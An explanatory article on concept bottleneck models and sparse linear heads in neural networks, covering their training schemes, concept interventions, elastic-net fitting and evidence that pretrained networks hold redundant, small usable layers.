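# Concept bottleneck models and sparse linear heads, and whether small interpretable layers already exist in pretrained networks

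## What are concept bottleneck models and sparse linear heads?

Concept bottleneck models and sparse linear heads are two ways to make the last step of a neural network's computation simple enough for a person to understand. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of a species, through many layers of arithmetic, and people usually cannot interpret the numbers in between. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "has a yellow belly", and then computes its answer from those predictions. A sparse linear head computes the answer from a few features that the network learned on its own, which may not have names.

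Suppose three networks classify the same photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, a black bird with a red eye. An ordinary network such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers and uses all of them to score every species, so its prediction is hard to explain even when it is right. A concept bottleneck model estimates whether the bird has each of 112 attributes that birdwatchers use, such as wing colour and beak shape, and predicts the species from those estimates. A network with a sparse head uses a few learned features instead. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores each species using three features from a pool of thirty. In that network, the Bronzed Cowbird and the very similar Shiny Cowbird share two features, and a feature that responds to a red eye distinguishes them. On a photograph in which the red was pale and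 hard to see, that feature stayed close to zero, and the other two narrowed the species only to a group of black birds.

### Backbone and linear head

The three networks share a basic plan. A *backbone* turns the input into a vector of learned features, h₁ to hₙ, and does almost all of the computing. A *linear head*, the last layer, then scores each possible answer by a weighted sum:

score of class c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

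Each class has its own weights w and constant b, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. When the features are zero or above, a positive weight makes a feature count in favour of the class, a negative weight makes it count against the class, and a zero weight gives it no effect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) proposed keeping the backbone for its predictive power and trying to understand the network through its head, since people can follow a small linear model but not a deep one. However, with 2,048 features and 200 bird species, an ordinary network's head has 409,600 weights, which is too many to follow, and no one has said what any of the features stands for.

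In a concept bottleneck model, a layer of concept values sits between the backbone and the head. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to the concept values and f computes the answer from those values alone. For birds, they made f a single linear layer on the 112 attributes. For grading arthritis in knee x-rays, they used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and made f a small three-layer network. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks in *What's in the Bottle?* and report that linear heads have since become by far the most common choice.

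### Fixing what units mean, or limiting how many count

A concept bottleneck makes the last step readable by fixing what each unit means. In the original version, people label the training images with attributes, and the network trains each unit of the concept layer to predict one of those attributes. A sparse head instead sets nearly all its weights to zero, so a person who wants to know why the network chose a class has only a few features to look at. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aimed for an average of five features per class, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

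A layer can have either property without the other. Even if every unit has a name, the layer can be far too long to read, because a decision that rests on hundreds of small contributions is hard to follow even when each one is labeled. The bird model of Koh and colleagues weighs 112 attributes for each species, and later designs use many more. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes methods that draw their concepts from a list of 20,000 common English words.

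A short list can still consist of features that nobody can name. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock and colleagues checked this on bird photographs. For every feature and every attribute in the dataset, they took the feature's average value on photographs with the attribute, subtracted its average on photographs without it, and divided the difference by the feature's range. Some features matched a colour and one matched a needle-shaped bill, but others matched no attribute. This is partly because a single feature often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Wong and colleagues had a related problem when they made pictures of what activates each feature. Such pictures are often hard to interpret for standard vision networks, so they illustrated their main results with adversarially trained networks, whose features tend to be closer to human ones.

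A concept unit is named for what it is meant to measure, which may not match what it actually measures. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) gives the example of a "tail" concept scored by CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The score rises on photographs that show only a cat's face, because "tail", "hair" and "muzzle" are associated in CLIP's representation, so a high score does not mean that a tail is visible.

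The two designs also differ in accuracy, though in no fixed order. *Take 5* puts them side by side on the same 200 bird species, with two different backbones:

| Design | Inputs to the head | Inputs used per species | Named in advance | Accuracy with Inception-v3 | Accuracy with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1,024 or 2,048 | all | no | 82.3% | 86.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 112 | 112 | yes | 80.1% | 76.8% |
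| Sparse head, features retrained to fit it | 50 | 5 on average | no | 78.3% | 84.0% |

The concept bottleneck scores higher than the sparse head with Inception-v3, the older vision network that Koh and colleagues used, but more than seven points lower with ResNet-50. That figure comes from the sparse head's developers, who had less reason than the bottleneck's inventors to tune the bottleneck well, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Several of the systems that Knab and colleagues survey combine the two ideas by putting a sparse head on top of named concepts.

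### From attributes to bottlenecks

The idea of passing through named properties predates the current generation of neural networks. In 2009 three computer vision groups published versions of it. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They took a table that rates 50 kinds of animal on 85 attributes, assembled over 30,000 images to match it, and trained detectors for the attributes. They could then recognise a new animal from a description of its attributes. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, compared faces through describable traits such as age. As a substitute that needed no manual labels, they also used how closely a region of the face resembles the same region in particular reference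 people.

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* that recognition systems should describe objects as well as name them, so that they could report a "spotty dog" or say that an unknown animal is hairy and four-legged. They used both semantic attributes, such as "spotty", and discriminative ones of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not", which have no names but help with classification.

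Neural networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and predicting attributes first came to seem like a sacrifice of accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the approach in 2020 under the name "concept bottleneck models". They resized one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and added a training term that rewards each unit for matching its concept. They tried several training schedules, and the choice matters a good deal for what happens afterwards. On birds, their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the same network without concepts. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bird labels helped because every bird of a species was given the same attributes by majority vote, which removes noise and also ties the concepts closely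 to the species.

Sparse heads, which need no concept labels, came to deep networks a year later. Statisticians had long known how to fit linear models with few nonzero weights, but existing software could not handle the size of modern datasets, so Wong and colleagues wrote a solver that could. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, they found heads that used only 20 to 30 of 2,048 features per class and lost little accuracy.

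The need for labels held concept bottlenecks back until models like CLIP could score any phrase against any picture. The literature then grew quickly. The works that Knab and colleagues reviewed include two from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of them deal only with images, and much of that research uses pictures of birds.

### What the designs promise

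Researchers make four main claims for readable last layers. The most basic is that a person can inspect a decision. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model labels a photograph "living room" based on values of 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.6 for brightness. These values and their weights are the explanation. It is a good explanation only to the extent that "indoor" tracks indoor scenes, and the cat's tail example shows that it may not.

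Concept bottleneck models also let people correct individual concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that one value, and the head then recomputes the predicted severity of the arthritis. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. A correction changes only a value inside the model, so correcting "swelling" could improve the prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis. The radiologist can't make comparable corrections to a sparse head on unnamed features, because nobody can say what the right value of feature 7 would have been.

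Both designs should also make debugging easier. With a concept bottleneck, an engineer can check whether a mistake arose in detecting the concepts or in combining them. Wong and colleagues used a sparse head to examine a language model that flags toxic comments. An earlier version had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to stop. They found that the retrained model still relied on such words, but now as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of one insult lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed its classification from toxic to non-toxic.

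Finally, people should be able to predict what the model will do. Wong and colleagues showed untrained annotators pictures of a few features and asked which of three images the model would rate highest for a class. They were right 63% of the time with a sparse head and 36% with an ordinary one, where guessing would give 33%. The difference is real, but the task is narrow, and the result doesn't show whether people make better decisions with such a model.

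### Do ordinary networks already contain such a layer?

A network trained only for accuracy might also form a readable layer by itself, somewhere among its activations. Researchers would then need to find that layer instead of building one.

A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, taken after the nonlinearity, the simple function that the layer applies to its weighted sums. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons that researchers treat as a single feature. To find a direction for "stripes", for example, they collect a layer's activations on pictures with and without stripes, fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence. *Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, by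 setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes.

Probes and ablations support different conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal but may not help produce it, since something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer does affect refusals, at least on the prompts tested, though it may not be the only mechanism.

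Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need someone to choose a property beforehand. It learns to rebuild each activation vector h as h ≈ Dz, where D is a large learned dictionary of directions and z has only a few nonzero entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the neurons as the data to be explained and the features as the sparse factors behind them. Each input activates a short list of features, but as with a sparse head, someone still has to work out what they mean.

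There is some reason to think that ordinary networks contain interpretable parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers a decade ago inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to develop them. Most later work on language models moved away from neurons because researchers believed they were uninterpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes this, arguing that relatively few ordinary neurons can together produce a behaviour.

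An early result points the other way. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their ordinary bird network to recover the 112 attributes, and the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time on average, about three times as often as the concept bottlenecks. The network almost certainly held some of this information, since each species had a fixed list of attributes and the network named the species correctly more than 80% of the time. But the information was apparently not in a form that a weighted sum could recover as accurately. So the question is whether ordinary networks hold concepts in a few neurons or directions that people can find and name, and whether the networks' answers depend on them.

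## How does a concept bottleneck work, and what happens when someone corrects a concept?

Each training example for a concept bottleneck model f(g(x)) contains an input x, a list c of k concept values, such as "yellow crown: yes", and the right answer y. After training, the model needs only x. The backbone with its concept layer, g, estimates the concepts, and the head, f, computes the answer from those estimates alone.

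### Three ways to train it

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which differ mainly in what the head learns from. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far the estimated concepts are from their labels, and the task loss, L_Y, measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all examples.

- *Independent* training fits the two parts separately. g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The head learns from true concept labels and receives estimates only at test time.
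- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then freezes it. f then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so the head learns from the estimates.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ trades task accuracy against concept accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k units. A very large λ gives something close to sequential training. At intermediate values, the network can move a concept's value away from its label where this improves the answer. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

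### The first experiments

The knee data had 36,369 data points from a study of people at risk of osteoarthritis. Radiologists graded the severity of the disease, here on a scale from 0 to 3, and rated the ten clinical concepts. Errors on the knee task are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' rating. The bird data had 11,788 photographs.

| Model | Knee: error in severity | Knee: error in concepts | Birds: species wrong | Birds: attributes wrong |
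|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird task, joint training lost the least accuracy.

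Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species its own kind of scene in the training images and a different one in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The test was deliberately favourable to concepts, and the benefit might not hold for other sets of concepts or other changes to the images.

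Later work has not reproduced the small differences between training schemes. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) trained models under all three schemes on the same bird dataset. Their joint models reached 75% to 78% accuracy, but the independent model reached only 60% and the sequential model 53%. How much accuracy is lost by keeping the concept layer faithful evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

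### A correction worked through

Consider a model that distinguishes two birds, the Yellow Warbler and the Tennessee Warbler, by three concepts: a mostly yellow body (c₁), a yellow crown (c₂) and a white belly (c₃). The weights here are invented:

Yellow Warbler score = 2c₁ + 2c₂ − c₃

Tennessee Warbler score = −c₁ − c₂ + 2c₃ + 1

Someone photographs a Yellow Warbler in deep shade, and the model estimates the concepts as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The Yellow Warbler scores 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the Tennessee Warbler scores −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.3. The model predicts Tennessee Warbler and gives Yellow Warbler a probability of 33%.

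A birdwatcher sees that the body is yellow and changes c₁ from 0.2 to 1. The scores become 2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 and −1 − 0.3 + 0.8 + 1 = 0.5, so the answer switches to "Yellow Warbler", with a probability of 85%. This correction, called a concept intervention, doesn't require retraining the model or running the backbone again.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying true values from the dataset into the concept layer. In the knee task, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, and the first two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected whole groups of attributes at once, since a person who looks at a wing can tell whether it is black, red or white. Accuracy also rose substantially, but this took several groups, partly because they picked the groups at random.

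The bird results are optimistic because all images of a species share the same majority-voted labels, so correcting every concept effectively tells the model the species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a linear head given all 112 true attributes identifies the species correctly every time. On medical images of skin disease, where the available concepts do not determine the answer, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, still measured an error of about 29% after correcting every concept.

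Corrections can increase the error even when all the original estimates are right. Shin and colleagues tested this on bird photographs for which the model had every attribute correct. They applied a common convention that sets an attribute to zero if that part of the bird is out of view, and the error rose to more than seven times its original value. A Black Tern has black wings even when the photograph doesn't show them, so setting "black wings" to zero gives the head the wrong input. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting only visible attributes.

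Real correctors also make mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on a synthetic task of classifying robots. With at most one correction per robot, a concept bottleneck's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2% with a perfect corrector, 89.8% with an expert and 84.7% with a language model. When the language model corrected all the concepts, accuracy was 87.5%, no better than another model in the comparison that gave every robot the same answer. Some evidence suggests that people direct their effort sensibly. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant changed at least one concept were about five times as high when the model had detected concepts wrongly. Whether their decisions improve is a separate question that needs user studies.

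### Why training changes the response to corrections

Correcting a concept replaces the model's estimate with a label value, 0 or 1, which may not have appeared in the head's training inputs. Suppose a sequentially trained model usually estimates "white belly" at about 0.6 when the belly is white and 0.3 when it is not. Its head learns to treat 0.6 as a clear yes. If someone then enters 1, the value is far outside the range the head was trained on, and species with large weights on that concept can score too high. An independently trained head learns from zeros and ones, so corrected values match its training data, but it handles the model's estimates badly.

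The results fit this explanation. On the knee task, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two models before any correction and better than both once all ten concepts were corrected. Shin and colleagues likewise found that corrections generally helped most after independent training. On the skin images, correcting their sequential and joint models raised the average error, whichever concepts they chose to correct.

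With joint training, a concept's value may also no longer match its name exactly. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the knee data, the concept layer matched the concept labels less well, and replacing its values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. If a value carries information beyond its concept, which is called leakage, overwriting it also erases information that the head was using.

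The effect of a correction also depends on whether the head reads probabilities or logits. In the sequential and joint bird models, it reads logits. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections helped more in a joint model that passed probabilities to the head, but before any corrections that model got the species wrong 22.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

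In the knee experiments, replacing the small three-layer head with a linear one made corrections less effective, though accuracy before correction was similar. This result remains unexplained, and it is a problem for the field because the linear head is the one people can interpret.

### Why related concepts stay the same

In the warbler example, the birdwatcher changed the body colour to yellow, but the estimate for a yellow crown stayed at 0.3. A bird with a yellow body is more likely to have a yellow crown, so a person would revise both beliefs. A standard bottleneck can't do this, because g computes each estimate from the photograph before the correction is made, and the head combines the estimates without updating them. The user therefore has to correct the crown, the throat and the breast one at a time.

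Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this by having the backbone estimate how the concepts vary together. For each image it outputs a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ, which together define a multivariate normal distribution. After a correction moves the body's logit from μ_body to a new value η, the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution gives the crown's new mean:

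new μ_crown = μ_crown + (Σ_crown,body / Σ_body,body) × (η − μ_body)

The earlier estimates were 0.2 for the body and 0.3 for the crown, whose logits are −1.39 and −0.85. Suppose the birdwatcher corrects only the body, which sets its logit to 2, and the ratio of covariances is 0.5. The crown's logit then rises by 0.5 × 3.39 to about 0.85, a probability of 0.7. When the head uses that value, the probability of "Yellow Warbler" is 95% instead of 85%.

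In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose faster with this method than with a standard bottleneck, especially over the first few corrections, and was no lower before correction. An older method that predicts each concept from the ones before it also captures relations between concepts, but it took 15 times as long to run on the bird test set. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a simpler addition, a small module that updates the other concepts after each correction. These methods rely on correlations in the training data, so they could make errors on an unusual bird whose crown does not match its body.

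### Which concept to ask about

An expert's time is limited, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules on the bird data. They needed 43 corrections per photograph to halve the error when they picked attributes at random, but only 12 when they picked the attribute whose estimated probability was closest to 0.5. The gap was smaller when they corrected whole groups of attributes. Random picking then took 11 of the 28 groups, and the probability rule took 7.

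In the warbler example, this rule would select the white belly, estimated at 0.4. Correcting it to 0 gives scores of 1.0 and 0.5, which also changes the answer. But the rule can miss confident mistakes, and it selects attributes that hardly affect the result. Another rule accounts for each concept's effect on the answer. It computes the answer with the concept set to 1 and then to 0, measures how much each differs from the current answer, and weights the two differences by the concept's estimated probability. This worked best on the skin images. It needs about two runs of the head per concept, which take little time compared with questioning a dermatologist.

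Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when used on the hard cases in a batch than when divided equally among all the cases. This could work for a hospital checking a day's images together, but not for a system that has to answer each case as it arrives.

### Concept embedding models

A bottleneck can pass on only the information its concepts cover. Marcou and colleagues measured the effect of missing concepts by removing concepts from two datasets, the bird dataset and a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Their standard bottleneck passed on each concept as a strict yes or no.

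| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Linear head given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The bottleneck matches the ordinary network when it has a full set of concepts, but falls 17 to 24 points behind when the set is reduced. The concept embedding model in the third row makes up this difference.

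Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced this design, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For each concept the model does the following:

1. From the image, it computes two vectors, c⁺ for the case in which the concept is present and c⁻ for the case in which it is absent.
2. A small scoring function reads both vectors and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. Training compares p with the concept label.
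3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability: p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
4. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a linear head computes the answer from them.

To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0. If the model estimated p = 0.1 for a yellow crown, the head received a mix of 10% c⁺ and 90% c⁻. After the person corrects p to 1, the head receives only c⁺.

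The vectors improve accuracy because they can hold details that no concept label describes, but they also make the last step much harder to interpret. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, the usual size in these experiments, the head takes 1,792 inputs, nearly as many as the 2,048 features of an ordinary ResNet-50. Each concept has 16 weights per species, so no single number shows how much a yellow crown counts. Readers can still inspect the list of probabilities, but two photographs with identical probabilities can get different answers because c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the photograph.

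With nine concepts, a linear head given their true values classifies only 76.2% of the animals correctly, while the concept embedding model reaches 91.9% using its own estimates. Much of the model's accuracy must therefore come from something other than the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw a sign of this in their first study of the design, where the vectors for "has white wings" formed smaller clusters by species among birds with white wings.

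This extra information makes the model more tolerant of mistaken corrections. If someone wrongly marks a concept as absent, the head receives c⁻, which still contains useful details about the image. But when the image is poor, even a right correction may not help, because it can only choose between two vectors that the model has computed from the image, and noise may have spoiled both. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites similar earlier findings that, on unfamiliar inputs, models that let image information past the concepts could not recover their accuracy even with every concept corrected.

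### Preparing a model for corrections

Ordinary training never includes corrections, so it doesn't teach a model to use them well. Concept embedding models address this with a method called RandInt, which replaces each estimated concept probability with the true label a quarter of the time during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models trained with RandInt responded much better to corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left it out so that no method in their comparison was trained on corrections, and the concept embedding model then responded poorly. Comparisons between designs can therefore depend on whether RandInt was used in training.

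In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues went further by training the model to choose which concepts to have corrected. At each training step, the model picks a short series of concepts, receives their true values, and predicts the answer before and after. The loss penalises a wrong answer more heavily after the corrections, by a factor that grows with the number of corrections. A second term trains the model to imitate an ideal selection rule, which has access to the right answer and always picks the concept that would raise that answer's probability most. On birds, correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised accuracy by about 10%. After many corrections in random order, this model outperformed the earlier concept embedding model even when the ideal rule chose the earlier model's corrections. Before any correction, it was about one point less accurate on birds.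 It was also more responsive to malicious corrections, and its vectors carried more information beyond their concepts.

Such training matters most when the model has a residual channel, which carries information to the answer outside the named concepts. Marcou and colleagues added unnamed units beside the 22 bird concepts and varied their number. Without special training, correcting the concepts still improved accuracy with 20 unnamed units, but barely changed it with 500, because those units carried nearly all the information the head needed. Adding a loss that penalized wrong answers after correction made corrections improve accuracy substantially at both sizes. With 20 units, accuracy passed 90% once all 22 concepts were correct.

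The opposite approach is to restrict what information the concepts can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a penalty on extra information in the concept layer. With this penalty, accuracy rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected.

### What concept labels cost

In their original form, all of these methods need concept labels for the training data. For the birds, this meant judging 312 attributes on each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million yes-or-no decisions. Koh and colleagues could use only 112 of the attributes because the others occurred in too few species for a network to learn them well.

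The majority vote that cleans up these labels also removes real variation. Shin and colleagues give the example of Black Terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, though some have white. After voting, all of them are labelled black. The model then recognises a white-bellied tern most reliably when it wrongly predicts black underparts, so a user who correctly changes the colour to white can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers warn that the same practice could disadvantage minorities if a dataset's concepts included race.

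Labels can also save data. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the inputs have d dimensions, the k concepts and the answer are noisy linear functions, and the training set is very large. They compared how far an independent bottleneck and a direct linear model each fall short of the best possible predictor. The bottleneck's excess error, divided by the direct model's, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

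where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answers and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth as large as answer noise, the ratio is 0.1. If the two kinds of noise are equal, it is about 0.5. So labels are most worth buying when a few concepts suffice and people can judge them more reliably than the answer itself.

Knee x-rays come close to this case, since radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade the disease and have to look at the image anyway. Most tasks have no such list, which is one reason for the shift Knab and colleagues describe toward concepts from pretrained models.

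## How few learned features does a linear head need?

Wong and colleagues fit a sparse head by replacing only the last layer of a trained network and keeping the backbone unchanged. They run the training examples through the backbone and record the features in a table with one row per example and one column per feature (2,048 for a ResNet-50). They then fit a new head to this table, with a penalty that pushes most of the head's weights to zero.

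### The elastic net

Before fitting, they standardise the features by shifting and scaling each column to have mean zero and variance one. Otherwise, the penalty would depend on the features' units. A feature whose values are ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, so it would be penalised less.

The fitting method is the elastic net, which statisticians developed for ordinary linear models. For N examples with standardised features xᵢ and targets yᵢ, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

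(1/2N)·Σᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ·[α·Σⱼ|βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2)·Σⱼβⱼ²]

The first term is the prediction error, or the usual classification loss if the task is classification. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, which is half the sum of their squares.

The L1 penalty produces the zero weights. Removing a weight of 0.01 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the L2 penalty by only 0.00005, so the L2 penalty alone would leave thousands of tiny weights.

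The L2 penalty matters when features resemble each other. Suppose two features are exact copies. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.5 on each gives the same scores and the same L1 penalty. The L2 penalty is 0.5 for the single weight and 0.25 for the even split, so it favours the even split and makes the solution unique. Strongly correlated features therefore tend to enter the head together. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 in their speed tests, which makes the L1 penalty dominant.

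### Choosing one head

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so they fit a series of heads, called the regularization path. The first λ is just large enough to make every weight zero. They then lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. The order in which features enter the head roughly ranks their usefulness. On 50,000 small images, their solver computed a whole path in 33 minutes on a GPU, while the standard software took almost 13 hours on a CPU. Their solver took about six hours on ImageNet.

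To choose one head from the path, they set aside a tenth of the training data, measured every head's accuracy on it, and took the sparsest head whose accuracy was no more than 5% below the best. They present this limit as an illustration, and a stricter one would select a head with more features. The number of features needed therefore depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose.

### What the short heads keep

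On ImageNet, cutting the head to about 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy from 74.03% to 72.24%. Toxic-comment classifiers needed fewer than ten features.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a head's largest weights account for its behaviour. They measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (ten per class for images and five for text), then using only the remaining features. The text models are versions of BERT, a language model whose last layer has 768 features. Places-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene. Guessing would give 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, 10% on Places-10 and about 50% on the text tasks.

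| Task | Original head: all features | Top k only | All but top k | Sparse head: all features | Top k only | All but top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Places-10 | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Movie-review sentiment | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |
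| Obscene comments | 80.41% | 50.03% | 50.00% | 77.32% | 72.39% | 50.00% |

The sparse sentiment head gets its full 90.37% accuracy from five features, and without them it is close to guessing. In the original head, the five features with the largest weights give only 53.10%, while the other 763 give 91.28%, nearly as much as the whole head. A person who inspected only those five weights would learn almost nothing about how the original head classifies reviews. They might also be misled, because the feature with the second-largest weight for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

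Sparse heads do not always work this well. For a second BERT model, which its developers had retrained to reduce bias, the original head detected threats with 77.49% accuracy. The sparse head reached 68.96%, and its top five features alone reached 50%.

The test also has a weakness, because a score near 50% doesn't prove that the features used carry no information. Half of its comments are toxic and half are harmless, so a head that gives every comment the same answer scores exactly 50%. The original head for obscene comments scores about 50% with only its top five features and about 50% with only the others, but 80.41% with all of them. Both groups probably carry some information. The weights and the constant were fitted for all 768 features at once, so removing some of them can push every score to the same side of the threshold. The 53.10% for the five sentiment features may have a similar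 cause. The 91.28% is firmer evidence, since it shows that the original head can do without them.

### Many sets of features will do

The redundancy is clearest on Places-10, where the original head is about as accurate with only its ten largest weights per class as with only the remaining weights. Two non-overlapping sets of features can therefore give nearly the same accuracy.

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept a random 20% of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then fitted a new linear head on those neurons for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a head fitted on the whole layer, and different random draws gave very similar results.

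The number of neurons a linear head needs depends on the task and the layer's width. To keep 90% of the full layer's performance, a random 10% of the ResNet-50 neurons was enough for CIFAR-10, but a task with 102 kinds of flower needed about 80%. In a ResNet-50 trained with only eight neurons in the last hidden layer, a new head needed more than 90% of them. Random subsets seem to work in wide layers because they capture most of the variation in the data. When k was above about 20% of the layer's neurons, k random neurons did nearly as well as the k directions along which the activations vary most. When a smaller subset loses accuracy, the loss tends to come from a few classes, so average accuracy can hide it.

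Nanda and colleagues conclude that "small" layers like those of sparse heads and concept bottlenecks already exist in pretrained networks. These layers are small only in a loose sense, since 20% of 2,048 is still about 410 neurons, and the result does not show that the neurons are meaningful. If almost any 410 neurons are enough, there is no particular reason to expect the ones a person examines to correspond to concepts. The same redundancy makes a sparse head's choice of features somewhat arbitrary, because when several neurons carry nearly the same information, a small change in the data or in α can decide which of them gets a weight.

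### A refitted head makes a new model

A network with a sparse head has the same backbone as the original network but different weights in its final layer. An explanation of the sparse head is exact for the sparse-head network, but researchers have to check whether it also holds for the original.

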